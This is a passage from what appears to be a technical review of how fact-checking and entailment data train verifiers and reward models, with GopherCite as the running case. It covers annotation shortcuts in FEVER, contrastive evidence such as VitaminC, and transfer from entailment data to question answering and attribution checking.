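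Much of this came from negative phrases. In the training set, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, although only 20% of all claims were refuted. The figures for "failed to", "unable to" and "yet to" were between 88% and 90%. The interface discouraged annotators from using a plain "not", but they evidently found other stock ways to make a sentence false.

GopherCite used only supported and refuted claims, which makes clues in the claims' wording more powerful. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa model on this two-label version of the task reached 79.1% accuracy from the claims alone and 92.2% with the evidence. If the test claims were evenly balanced, as in FEVER's development set, guessing would score 50%, and more than two-thirds of the model's improvement over guessing would not depend on the evidence.

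The conversion preserves these clues. Putting "Is it true that" before a claim leaves its wording intact, so a model can learn that the answer to questions containing "never" or "failed to" is usually "No". In type B, the phrase appears in one of the answers. Still, the 13-point gap between the two RoBERTa results means that a fair number of cases need the evidence. A reward model that relied on wording would keep incurring loss on them, so training would push it to use the quotation in those cases.

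In 2019, prior knowledge seemed to add little to the accuracy of models that saw only the claim. Schuster and colleagues trained a small claim-only model twice, once with random word representations and once with representations learned from a large body of text, which can carry some knowledge of the world. Accuracy was 54.1% with the random representations and 57.3% with the learned ones.

Larger language models have learned far more facts. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged claims from nine datasets without evidence. It averaged 84.0 on a measure of how well its scores separated true claims from false ones, where 100 is perfect. The much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5 with retrieved documents. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) likewise found that models can resolve many claims from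 what they learned in training. This shortcut is especially likely to work on FEVER, because its claims come from popular Wikipedia pages, which are standard pretraining material. GopherCite's 7-billion-parameter reward model had probably learned far fewer facts than GPT-4.1, but it would still have recognised the more famous ones without evidence.

### Reversing the evidence

Schuster and colleagues built a test to find out how much FEVER-trained models rely on the evidence. For each of 239 FEVER examples, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence. One original claim was that Aristotle spent time in Athens, and its evidence was a sentence about his years at Plato's Academy. The new claim was that he did not visit Athens, and the new evidence stated that he never went there. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gave 956 examples. Every claim is supported once and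 refuted once, so a model can't predict the label from the claim alone.

Three models scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims but between 55.9% and 58.7% on the newly written pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Two people relabelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so faulty examples can't explain the drop.

The test doesn't distinguish models that rely on telltale phrases from models that rely on memorized facts, though. Much of the invented evidence is false, including a sentence in which Magic Johnson played only for the Giants. A model that has memorized that he played for the Lakers may fail on that pair even if it doesn't rely on telltale phrases. Both failures are equally bad in a model that judges support, because it is supposed to rely on the evidence shown.

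Changing the training method helped somewhat. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to examples whose wording pointed to the wrong label, which raised accuracy on the new pairs by just over three points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained a claim-only model alongside the main one and combined their predictions. The main model then learns little from claims whose labels can be guessed from the wording alone, so training concentrates on the rest. This raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, to about 66%.

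*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a deliberately weak one, so researchers didn't need to know the shortcut in advance. The method gained about five points, but accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Even with the best of these methods, models were far less accurate when the evidence was reversed than on FEVER itself.

### Whether current verifiers use the evidence

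A language model in 2026 starts out with better reading skills than BERT had, so one might expect it to take more notice of the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by taking evidence away. A verifier labels a claim and cites the sentences behind its verdict. The researchers delete those sentences from the document and ask again. If the verdict depended on them, the verifier should now answer "not enough information", which counts as an error because the original label still stands. The measure of sensitivity is the fall in accuracy as a share of the initial accuracy:

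sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after deletion / accuracy before)

The team applied this to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the released model, one fine-tuned on FEVER as usual, and one fine-tuned on FEVER with an additional copy of each example. The copy omitted the evidence and gave "not enough information" as the correct answer. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then sensitivity, as percentages.

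| Test set | As released | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with evidence-removed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1 / 43.8 | 96.2 / 10.8 | 95.7 / 99.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 82.7 / 47.7 | 90.0 / 9.8 | 89.4 / 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 69.4 / 37.1 | 84.5 / 3.9 | 74.9 / 95.6 |
| Check-COVID (claims about COVID-19) | 83.1 / 44.7 | 87.9 / 9.2 | 88.9 / 92.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the verifier much more accurate but much less dependent on its evidence. On FEVER, it still gave the right verdict for about 86% of claims after the sentences it had cited were removed. Its higher accuracy therefore didn't show that it had become better at judging evidence.

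Part of this effect comes from the set-up. Deng and colleagues left out all the claims that FEVER's annotators had labelled undecided, so the ordinary version was never trained to give that verdict. The remaining sentences may also have supported the claim. In Thorne and colleagues' checks, annotators had found only 72% of the evidence that experts found without a time limit. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, one expert added 34 sentences, and deleting a few of those would leave plenty of support. But incomplete evidence can't account for most of the effect, because the verifier trained on the additional copies changed its verdict almost every time.

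GopherCite also left out the undecided claims. Types A2 and B2 only partly make up for this, because their bad quotations are random sentences, whereas Deng and colleagues kept the rest of the original document.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) found an even larger failure by editing the claims. They replaced the number in true claims with a random one of the same length and left the evidence unchanged. Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B classified 87% of the altered claims as false. After fine-tuning on unedited claims and evidence, it classified only 12.5% of them as false, although its accuracy on the original true claims had risen from 86% to 96%. It had evidently learned to identify true claims by something other than their numbers. These results come from single training runs, but differences this large are very unlikely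 to be noise.

A model's prior beliefs can also keep it from following the evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models for verdicts without evidence, and treated a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. When a confident verdict was wrong, accurate evidence corrected it only 25% to 44% of the time. DeepSeek-v3 corrected its verdict in 41% of these cases, compared with 67% when its verdicts had varied.

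Sun and colleagues also gave the models doctored evidence that contradicted their confident, correct verdicts. The models changed their verdicts between 28% and 70% of the time. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure because a fact-checker should resist false sources, but a model judging whether evidence supports an answer should change its verdict every time. Training a reward model on facts it has already memorized gives it no practice at this, since memory and evidence lead to the same answer.

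Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, report a weaker sign of the same problem. They prompted a system built on Llama 3.1 to write supporting, refuting or neutral documents about a claim and used these to search for evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each type of prompt, but the final verdicts stayed much the same. That could mean the system did not use the evidence, or that different evidence led to the same conclusion.

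### From one fact-checking set to another

If training on FEVER teaches a general ability to judge evidence, it should at least improve performance on other fact-checking datasets. This transfer is easier than the one GopherCite needed, since the task and the labels stay the same. In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) trained RoBERTa-large on each of 11 datasets and tested it on the others. With three labels, even the best transfer to a dataset was on average 20.8% worse than training on that dataset.

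Results were better when the task included only supported and refuted claims, which is the version closest to GopherCite's. The table shows how well a model trained on FEVER claims and their marked evidence sentences performed on other datasets. F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced set.

| Tested on | Source of the claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | experts, about scientific findings | 87.4 |
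| FoolMeTwice | players of a game based on Wikipedia | 84.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | the internet, about climate change | 80.2 |
| VitaminC | annotators, about edits to Wikipedia | 79.8 |
| COVID-Fact | a Reddit forum on COVID-19 | 64.0 |
| FAVIQ | questions from real users, converted to claims | 61.6 |
| PubHealth | fact-checking sites and health news | 58.3 |

FAVIQ is the most relevant of these because its claims started out as questions. FAVIQ turned questions into claims, while GopherCite turned claims into questions. The evidence is from Wikipedia, as in FEVER, so the subject matter isn't the obstacle. FAVIQ gives a whole paragraph as evidence instead of selected sentences, but that doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, because training on FEVER with whole paragraphs lowered the score to 55.1. The questions people ask apparently differ from the claims annotators write in ways that affect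 a verifier's performance. This makes converted claims less promising as training data, although results from a 355-million-parameter model from 2019 may overstate the problem.

Refuted claims were the hardest category on almost every dataset. When Pan and colleagues tested models on FEVER after training them on other datasets, the average F1 was 42.5 for supported claims and 28.2 for refuted claims. Recognizing contradiction therefore transferred least well, although the converted claims were well suited to teaching it.

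The three-label model scored 62.1 on VitaminC when trained on all 145,327 FEVER claims, but only 22.2 when trained on 800. Half of VitaminC's claims are supported, and a model that labels every claim "supported" would also score 22.2. On the other three test sets, the model trained on 800 claims scored within half a point of what that strategy would produce. With so few examples, it had apparently learned only to agree, an extreme case of the affirmative habit.

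GopherCite's 5,817 comparisons fall between these two amounts. Its reward model was about 20 times larger than RoBERTa-large and also learned from human comparisons, so it probably needed fewer examples. But Pan and colleagues' result suggests that using so little of FEVER may have limited the benefit.

Training data from the right field can be more useful than a large general collection. *MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) describes FEVER as generalising poorly to scientific claims. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' score of 87.4 on SciFact, but the tasks were different. Their test supplied the right sentences and allowed two labels, while the MULTIVERS verifier had to judge whole abstracts and had a third label for insufficient information.

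Wadden and colleagues more than doubled performance on new scientific datasets by adding examples labelled with simple rules. For instance, they treated the title of a research paper as a claim and its abstract as the supporting evidence. The same approach would suit long answers. A developer could automatically make supported and unsupported versions of existing explanations that cite a source, and these would probably resemble users' questions more than FEVER claims do. Pan and colleagues also report substantial gains from a few human-labelled examples from the target dataset.

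### Making the evidence decide

The easiest remedy is to balance the labels. The 5,817 comparisons could have used equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, since FEVER has ten times as many refuted claims as that would require. A preference for "Yes" would then be right only half the time in types A and B. The reward model could still use telltale phrases and prior knowledge as shortcuts. For example, a claim containing "did not" would remain more likely to be false.

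Types A2 and B2 need quotations that are harder to reject. Menick and colleagues don't specify where their random sentences came from, but sentences from unrelated pages are easy to reject by topic alone. GopherCite's real candidates quote pages that Google returned for the question, so a bad quotation is typically on topic but doesn't establish the answer. Other sentences from the same page as the real evidence would be better training examples.

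Thorne and colleagues compared similar options for FEVER's undecided claims, taking evidence sentences either at random from all of Wikipedia or from the page that best matched the claim. Random sentences gave higher accuracy when the test supplied the correct evidence. But they gave lower accuracy, 23.5% compared with 32.6%, when the system had to find the evidence itself and got credit only if that evidence was correct. The model trained on random sentences tended to treat related but uninformative sentences as supporting or refuting the claim.

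Some sentences from the same page may support the answer after all. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for evidence that FEVER's annotators had missed, and removed whatever at least two of the models identified. Without this step, sensitivity was just as high, but the verifier got both the label and the evidence right for only 67% of SciFact claims instead of 85%.

Minimally edited evidence stops a model from scoring the answer and the quotation separately, which harder quotations and balanced labels would not do. For example, the question "Have there been more than 400 confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany?" can be paired with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, one giving 349 cases and the other 444. "Yes" should win with 444, and "No" with 349. Both answers are judged against the same quotation in each case, so the quotation's score, f, cancels. The answer's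 score, g, would then have to be higher for "Yes" than for "No" in one case and lower in the other. No g can meet both conditions, so a model can get both cases right only by comparing the answer with the quotation.

The two sentences come from VitaminC, a dataset introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021). Annotators examined 304,671 edited Wikipedia sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these edits, they wrote, where possible, one claim that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. They were asked to avoid copying exact phrases and values, so that supported claims wouldn't share more words with the evidence than refuted ones. They also edited the evidence for FEVER claims by hand, which brought the total to almost 490,000 claim–evidence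 pairs.

A small ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its verdict only 56% of the time when researchers swapped in evidence that should have changed it. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%, while accuracy on FEVER fell by less than a point. A larger ALBERT model improved from 65% to 91%. With the total fixed at 100,000 examples, accuracy on adversarial tests still rose as VitaminC's share increased, so the gain wasn't simply due to more data. These tests favour VitaminC somewhat, because some use the same type of hand-edited evidence as its training examples.

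Training on VitaminC also transferred better to a different task. On MNLI, a broad collection of entailment data, the larger model scored 79% after training only on VitaminC and 38% after training only on FEVER. Guessing would give about 33%, so training on FEVER alone barely helped with ordinary entailment examples.

Converting VitaminC into comparisons would have been no harder than converting FEVER. Each claim would become a question that appears twice, once with each version of the evidence, with "Yes" as the preferred answer in one comparison and "No" in the other. This would balance the labels for every claim, so a reward model that relied only on telltale wording or prior knowledge would be right 50% of the time.

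Editing only the evidence isn't enough either. Aarnes and Setty taught their verifier to catch altered numbers by training it on edited claims, but it then did badly on VitaminC, where the evidence is edited instead. It got both versions right for only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% without fine-tuning. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that something had "grossed more than $25 million". It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which had been enough to catch the edited claims. Training on VitaminC alone raised the share of pairs it got right to 97%, but accuracy on the edited claims and their originals was 81%. Training on both kinds of edit gave 97% on the VitaminC pairs and 98% on the edited claims and their originals.

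## Experiments that carry entailment training over to question answering

GopherCite depended on transfer from judging claims to judging answers to questions. By 2022, two controlled studies had already tested this transfer, one with yes-or-no questions and the other with short extracted answers. Both relied mainly on entailment data.

### Natural yes-or-no questions

For *BoolQ* (2019), Clark, Lee and colleagues collected about 16,000 yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, an annotator found a Wikipedia passage that settled it, then marked the answer. The people asking had not seen the passage, so they had no reason to reuse its wording. One question was "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?", and a sentence in its passage says the inland taipan's venom is the most toxic of any snake's. The answer is therefore no, although the sentence contains no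 negation and doesn't mention sea snakes. By Clark and colleagues' count, recognising a paraphrase is enough to answer only 38.7% of the questions.

The wording of BoolQ's questions only weakly predicts their answers. BERT reached 64.5% accuracy from the questions alone, compared with 62.2% for always answering "yes". The wording of FEVER's claims predicts their labels much better, so improvements on BoolQ are less likely to come from telltale phrases.

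The main experiment used a small recurrent network, which reads text word by word and starts with little knowledge of language. Clark and colleagues trained it on one other dataset, then on BoolQ's 9,400 training questions, and averaged the results of five runs.

| First training set | What the model learns to do | Examples | BoolQ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.6 |
| MNLI | label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral | 392,000 | 75.6 |
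| SNLI | the same, for photo captions | 351,000 | 73.2 |
| Natural Questions | pick the paragraph that contains the answer | 93,000 | 72.8 |
| QNLI | tell whether a sentence contains the answer | 108,000 | 71.4 |
| MS MARCO | answer yes-or-no questions from web snippets | 39,000 | 71.4 |
| Quora pairs | tell whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 71.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | tell the right answer from a distractor | 130,000 | 69.8 |
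| RACE | answer multiple-choice exam questions | 549,000 | 68.4 |

MNLI added 6 points, almost twice as much as Natural Questions, even though Natural Questions is more similar to BoolQ. With about 3,200 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of roughly 1.5 points, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable. The amount of data doesn't explain MNLI's lead, because the Quora dataset was nearly as large and added less than 2 points. But SNLI barely beat Natural Questions despite having almost four times as many examples, so entailment data are not always clearly better.

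Clark and colleagues then removed one label at a time from MNLI. Accuracy fell to 72.9% without the contradictions and 73.0% without the entailments, but only to 74.8% without the neutral pairs. Each removal cut the data by about a third, so the type of example mattered more than the number. Without contradictions, training on MNLI helped no more than training to choose paragraphs from Natural Questions. Both tasks then contrast text that establishes a statement with text that doesn't, but include none that contradicts it. Clark and colleagues suggest that contradictions are MNLI's main advantage.

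This favours GopherCite's type A and B comparisons, in which the quotation contradicts one of the answers. The random quotations in types A2 and B2 are more like neutral pairs. However, every BoolQ passage is supposed to answer its question, so learning to recognise passages that don't helps a model little there. A reward model has to score many on-topic quotations that neither support nor contradict the answer, so neutral examples would probably help it more than they helped on BoolQ.

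Entailment training also helped BERT, which had already learned from 3.3 billion words of text. Its accuracy on the test set rose from 76.7% to 80.4%, compared with 90% for human annotators. The gain again depended on MNLI's contradiction examples. On the development set, BERT scored 78.1% without MNLI, 82.2% with it and 78.4% with the contradictions removed.

None of the models did better than always answering "yes" until they had trained on BoolQ itself. Entailment data made the BoolQ examples more useful but could not replace them. GopherCite's design fits this finding because its reward model learned from the converted claims alongside human comparisons.

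### Stronger models and fewer examples

The benefit of entailment training shrank as models improved. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-large, which scored 86.6% on BoolQ without extra data. Training on MNLI first raised the score by 1.4 points, which removed about 10% of the remaining errors, compared with 16% for BERT and 20% for the recurrent network. GopherCite's much larger reward model may have had even less to gain.

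Training on QAMR and QA-SRL, two question-answering sets built around spans of text, again made virtually no difference. The same was true of SciTail, an entailment set without contradictions, though it is also much smaller than MNLI. These results agree with Clark and colleagues' explanation. But training on the sentiment of film reviews added 0.9 points, only half a point less than MNLI, so gains this small don't necessarily reflect skill at judging evidence.

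MultiRC is closer to a reward model's task, because the model has to decide which of several proposed answers to a question are true according to a paragraph. Training on MNLI, an entailment dataset, raised the MultiRC score by 6.5 points from a baseline of 47.4. Training on CosmosQA, whose multiple-choice questions require inferring what blog posts leave unstated, raised the same baseline by 10.1 points.

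Extra data help most when examples of the target task are scarce. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) gave the smaller RoBERTa-base only 1,000 examples of each target task. With those examples alone, it did no better on BoolQ than always answering "yes". The table shows its scores when it was trained on another dataset first. It includes DROP for comparison because the model had to extract its answers for that task.

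| First training set | BoolQ | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 43.4 |
| MNLI | 75.9 | 44.0 |
| RACE | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| SQuAD | 62.2 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 68.3 | 59.8 |
| IMDb film reviews | 68.1 | 43.3 |

Training on answer extraction helped with extraction but did little for yes-or-no questions. Training on SQuAD 2.0 raised the BoolQ score by 6 points, but training on film reviews raised it by the same amount. *Does QA-based intermediate training help fine-tuning language models for text classification?* (2021) similarly reports that training on SQuAD 2.0 always helped with other question answering but did not generally help with classification.

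Training on RACE had slightly hurt the recurrent network, but it helped RoBERTa as much as MNLI did. The recurrent network had answered only 42.3% of RACE's four-option questions correctly, so it had learned little that could transfer. Datasets seem to help when they teach a model to judge a statement against a text rather than find a span in it, and some question-answering datasets do teach this. This supports adding non-extractive examples to a reward model's training data, but it gives less reason to prefer fact-checking claims as their source.

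### Correct answers without support

Some answers counted as correct in BoolQ lack support in the text. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues had annotators look for evidence for 2,378 BoolQ questions. The annotators saw about 500 words around the original passage, but judged 315 questions (13%) unanswerable from the text. One was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, which the text did not mention. Some of these cases may be due to changes in Wikipedia, because the annotators worked from a different version than the one used for BoolQ.

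Other answers have to be inferred from what a passage doesn't mention. When asked whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team, a model should answer "no", because the passage describes her competing at the trials and would have mentioned it if she had qualified. Clark and colleagues put 6.6% of questions in this category. The inference is reasonable, but a GopherCite rater might not find such a quotation convincing enough to mark the answer as supported.

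BoolQ's answers are also only one word, "yes" or "no". They are non-extractive but not open-ended, and both are always on-topic replies, so the model never has to judge plausibility. It also never has to assess an explanation that the evidence supports only in part. The BoolQ results are therefore most relevant to type A, whose questions have the same form, and are only weak evidence about answers to how and why questions.

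### Turning a question and its answer into a statement

An entailment model compares two pieces of text, but judging an answer involves a question, an answer and some evidence. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, therefore used a language model to merge the question and answer into one statement. For example, the question "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and the answer "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." This is the reverse of type B of GopherCite's conversion, which turned claims into questions.

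A second language model rewrites the sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense by itself. The original sentence begins "The series focuses on Eleanor Shellstrop" and later mentions that Michael, played by Ted Danson, introduces her to a "Heaven-like utopia". The model changes "The series" to "The series The Good Place". An entailment model then checks whether the rewritten sentence implies the statement. It rejects the statement because nothing in the sentence implies that Michael is the bad guy.

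Both rewriting steps improved the results. Clark and colleagues had seen no benefit from turning BoolQ's questions into statements, but a yes-or-no question already contains the whole claim, while an answer such as "Ted Danson" makes a claim only when combined with its question.

Chen, Choi and Durrett took a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and first tested it on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage can't answer. One question asks which naval base fell to the Normans, but the passage describes Dyrrachium, an important naval base, falling to the Byzantines. The model rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering system proposed for unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. Its training included no SQuAD 2.0 examples, so what it learned from MNLI did transfer, but about one in five of its decisions was wrong.

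The larger test was selective answering, in which a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and F1 here measures how closely its answers match the reference answers. The base system had been trained on Natural Questions, and the researchers tested it on that set and four others: TriviaQA, SQuAD 2.0, an adversarial version of SQuAD and the biomedical set BioASQ.

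Verifiers trained only on MNLI or only on FEVER did poorly when their scores alone determined which questions to answer. The researchers then ran the base system on the Natural Questions training set and converted its answers into about 191,000 statement–evidence pairs, labelling a pair as entailed if the answer was correct. A verifier trained on these pairs and an equal number from MNLI did about as well as the base system's confidence. Combining that verifier's score with the base system's confidence worked best. At 20% coverage, average F1 rose from 81.6 to 87.1, closing 30% of the gap to a perfect score.

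### Testing the negative result

The FEVER-only verifier's failure is weaker evidence against GopherCite's idea than it seems, because the test counts accepting a correct answer as right whether or not the evidence supports it. For example, rejecting "Ted Danson" counts as an error because Danson does play the bad guy, even though the evidence doesn't show it.

Chen, Choi and Durrett examined 300 errors by the verifier trained on both MNLI and the converted pairs, 100 from each of three datasets.

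| Cause of the apparent error | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier misjudged the evidence | 51 | 16 | 68 | 135 |
| The answer was right but the evidence was inadequate | 23 | 42 | 2 | 67 |
| The missing information was elsewhere in the passage | 11 | 16 | 4 | 31 |
| The answer was acceptable but differed slightly from the reference | 3 | 13 | 7 | 23 |
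| The reference answers were wrong or incomplete | 5 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| The rewriting went wrong | 7 | 2 | 9 | 18 |

In the 67 cases of inadequate evidence, the verifier correctly judged that the evidence did not support the answer. In one, the answer was that John von Neumann developed the central processing unit, but the evidence stated only that he had distributed a paper about a computer called EDVAC. The verifier was also right to reject the answer in another 31 cases, given the sentence it saw. Together these make up 98 of the 220 right answers that it rejected. It was also mostly correct in the 49 cases of acceptable answers and faulty references. It clearly misjudged the evidence in fewer than half of the 300 cases.

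The differences between datasets support the same conclusion. SQuAD 2.0 supplies each question with its own passage, so right answers rarely have inadequate evidence. The MNLI-only verifier beat the base system's confidence on SQuAD 2.0 and on the adversarial version of SQuAD. It fell furthest behind on Natural Questions, where almost a quarter of the examined errors were correct rejections. However, the base system had trained on Natural Questions, which would have given it an advantage there anyway.

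The scoring method can't explain the whole failure, though. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, 15 of those correct answers have inadequate evidence, and all 30 wrong answers are unsupported. A perfect judge of support would reject the 15, and the test would count each rejection as an error. But at 20% coverage, the judge could still choose all 20 answers from the 55 that are both right and supported, with no loss of accuracy. Strictness lowers the score only at high coverage. Chen, Choi and Durrett describe the stand-alone verifiers' performance as low without limiting this to high coverage, so some of the weakness is probably real.

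The breakdown also doesn't cover the FEVER-only verifier, whose errors might have had different causes. That verifier's failure shows that training on FEVER alone did not teach it to pick out correct answers, but how well it judged whether evidence supports an answer is still unknown.

The positive result has a similar problem. The researchers labelled a converted pair as entailed whenever the answer was right, which taught the verifier to accept some answers that the evidence didn't support. Part of its improvement may have come from learning which answers tend to be right. Adding MNLI improved the combined system further, including on datasets it had not trained on, which suggests that better judgement of evidence also contributed. Developers who want a model to judge whether evidence supports an answer should label the training examples on that basis, as GopherCite's raters did.

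### Longer evidence

In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization* (2021), Mishra, Patel and colleagues attribute many failures of transfer to the short *premises* (the texts that serve as evidence) in entailment data. Premises average 22 words in MNLI and 271 in RACE. They converted RACE into entailment data by merging each question and answer option into a statement and using the whole passage as the premise. They then tested RoBERTa models on other tasks without further training. The table gives balanced accuracy for summary checking and accuracy for the other tasks.

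| Test | Guessing | Trained on MNLI | Trained on converted RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (several sentences) | 50.0 | 60.6 | 77.4 |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 33.3 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| CosmosQA (blog posts) | 33.3 | 38.1 | 73.6 |
| FactCC (checking summaries) | 50.0 | 51.9 | 86.6 |

Mishra and colleagues ruled out shared vocabulary and the conversion method as explanations. But RACE also resembles the first three tests in format, since all of them consist of questions about a passage with several proposed answers. The researchers didn't train a model on RACE with shortened passages, which would have tested the effect of length more directly.

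Summary checking is better evidence for their view because it involves no questions. Splitting each article into short segments and keeping the highest score raised the MNLI model's balanced accuracy on this task from 51.9% to 69.9%. The same method lowered its accuracy on DREAM from 67.8% to 42.3%, presumably because the evidence in a dialogue is often spread over several turns.

Chen, Choi and Durrett shortened the evidence, and their method did much better than one modelled on Mishra and colleagues' approach, which kept the longer text. The gain was mainly on the two SQuAD sets, where questions often differ from the passage in a single detail, which is easier to catch in one sentence. On Natural Questions and BioASQ, however, their MNLI-only verifier did better with the full text. Shortened evidence may leave out the information that establishes the answer.

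GopherCite's reward model read only the quotation, so long premises were less of a problem for it than for a system that judges whole pages. Long answers are harder to handle. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) notes that one summary sentence may combine several facts from different parts of the source. Training on MNLI's sentence pairs or FEVER's single-fact claims does little to teach a model to check such sentences.

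### Transfer in newer models

More recent experiments use much more capable models, but they test only some of the steps between verification data and open-ended answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recognise when a text contains enough information to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, was right on 93.0% of 115 hand-labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model scored 82.6%, although it was also given the reference answer. Searching the text for the reference answer scored 80.9%, two fewer correct answers than the entailment model.

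The comparison is slightly unfair to the entailment model, which checks for one particular answer when the text may support a different one. Even so, a general-purpose model did better with almost no task-specific training. A developer who starts from such a model may need verification data less than GopherCite's team did in 2022.

Stronger models can still give correct answers that the text doesn't support. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, but many remained after the researchers excluded questions that the models could answer without any text. A test that scores only correctness would count all these answers as successes. Combining a judgement of sufficiency with the model's confidence produced a 2% to 10% increase in the share of given answers that were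 correct. Chen, Choi and Durrett had also found that the two signals worked best together.

Large language models can still learn shortcuts from entailment data. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on such data improved scores on standard inference tests but made models rely more on word frequency. The fine-tuned models did poorly on examples where word frequency pointed to the wrong label. Gains on standard tests may therefore overstate how much the training will help with users' questions, as they did with FEVER.

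Learning to verify may also make a model better at answering. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems. They trained another copy of each only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. On six mathematics benchmarks, the two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.9% and 38.4%, and the copy trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Training models to solve problems improved their judging less reliably. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training it to judge raised that accuracy to 65.7%.

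Reference answers supplied the labels, and the models had no quoted evidence to check. This kind of training may also work less well on factual questions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to verify their own factual answers and withhold doubtful ones. On HotpotQA, one version of the method made Gemma-2-9b more selective, reducing its wrong answers from 46.7% of questions to 16.1%, but its correct answers also fell, from 37.0% to 26.1%.

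A model can get better at verifying answers without being able to produce a correct one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Models with 1 billion parameters learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones, but those tested on producing routes never produced a correct one. GopherCite's reward model was separate from the model that wrote the answers, so anything the reward model learned from FEVER could affect the answers only through its scores.

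## Verifiers trained on fact-checking data and tested on generated answers

By 2023, AI search engines such as New Bing were answering questions in full sentences with citations. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit which found that the citations fully supported only 52% of the engines' statements. Having people check the citations cost about a dollar per example, so several research groups trained verifiers, largely on fact-checking and entailment data, to do it instead.

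These experiments come closest to testing what GopherCite's developers hoped for, because the training data are similar and language models wrote the test answers. The main difference is that a verifier labels one answer at a time, while a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

### Borrowed data and Bing's answers

AttrScore, a method from Yue and colleagues, labels a statement by whether the cited source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The training set combined 20,000 fact-checking examples from FEVER, VitaminC and five other collections; 20,000 entailment examples; 20,000 examples made from Natural Questions; and 3,800 summaries labelled for errors.

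The Natural Questions examples resemble GopherCite's conversions but give a model fewer shortcuts. One question is which apostle had a thorn in his side. Pairing the correct answer, Paul, with a passage on the origin of the phrase makes a supported example. Changing the answer to Phillip, or changing Paul to John in the passage, makes a contradiction. For the third label, the researchers swapped in a passage found by keyword search, about the Old English letter called thorn. Such a passage shares words with the question, so it is harder to reject than GopherCite's random sentences. ChatGPT also expanded the short answers into full sentences.

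One test used 4,000 examples that the researchers made in the same way from six other question-answering sets. For the more important test, they wrote new questions in 12 subject areas and labelled 242 examples of New Bing's answers themselves. The table gives accuracy on both tests and an F1 score for recognising contradictions in Bing's answers.

| Model | Simulated answers | Bing answers | Contradictions in Bing answers |
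|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, prompted | 34.6 | 41.4 | 13.3 |
| Vicuna 13B, fine-tuned | 66.0 | 72.1 | 37.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 65.0 | 49.8 | 25.2 |
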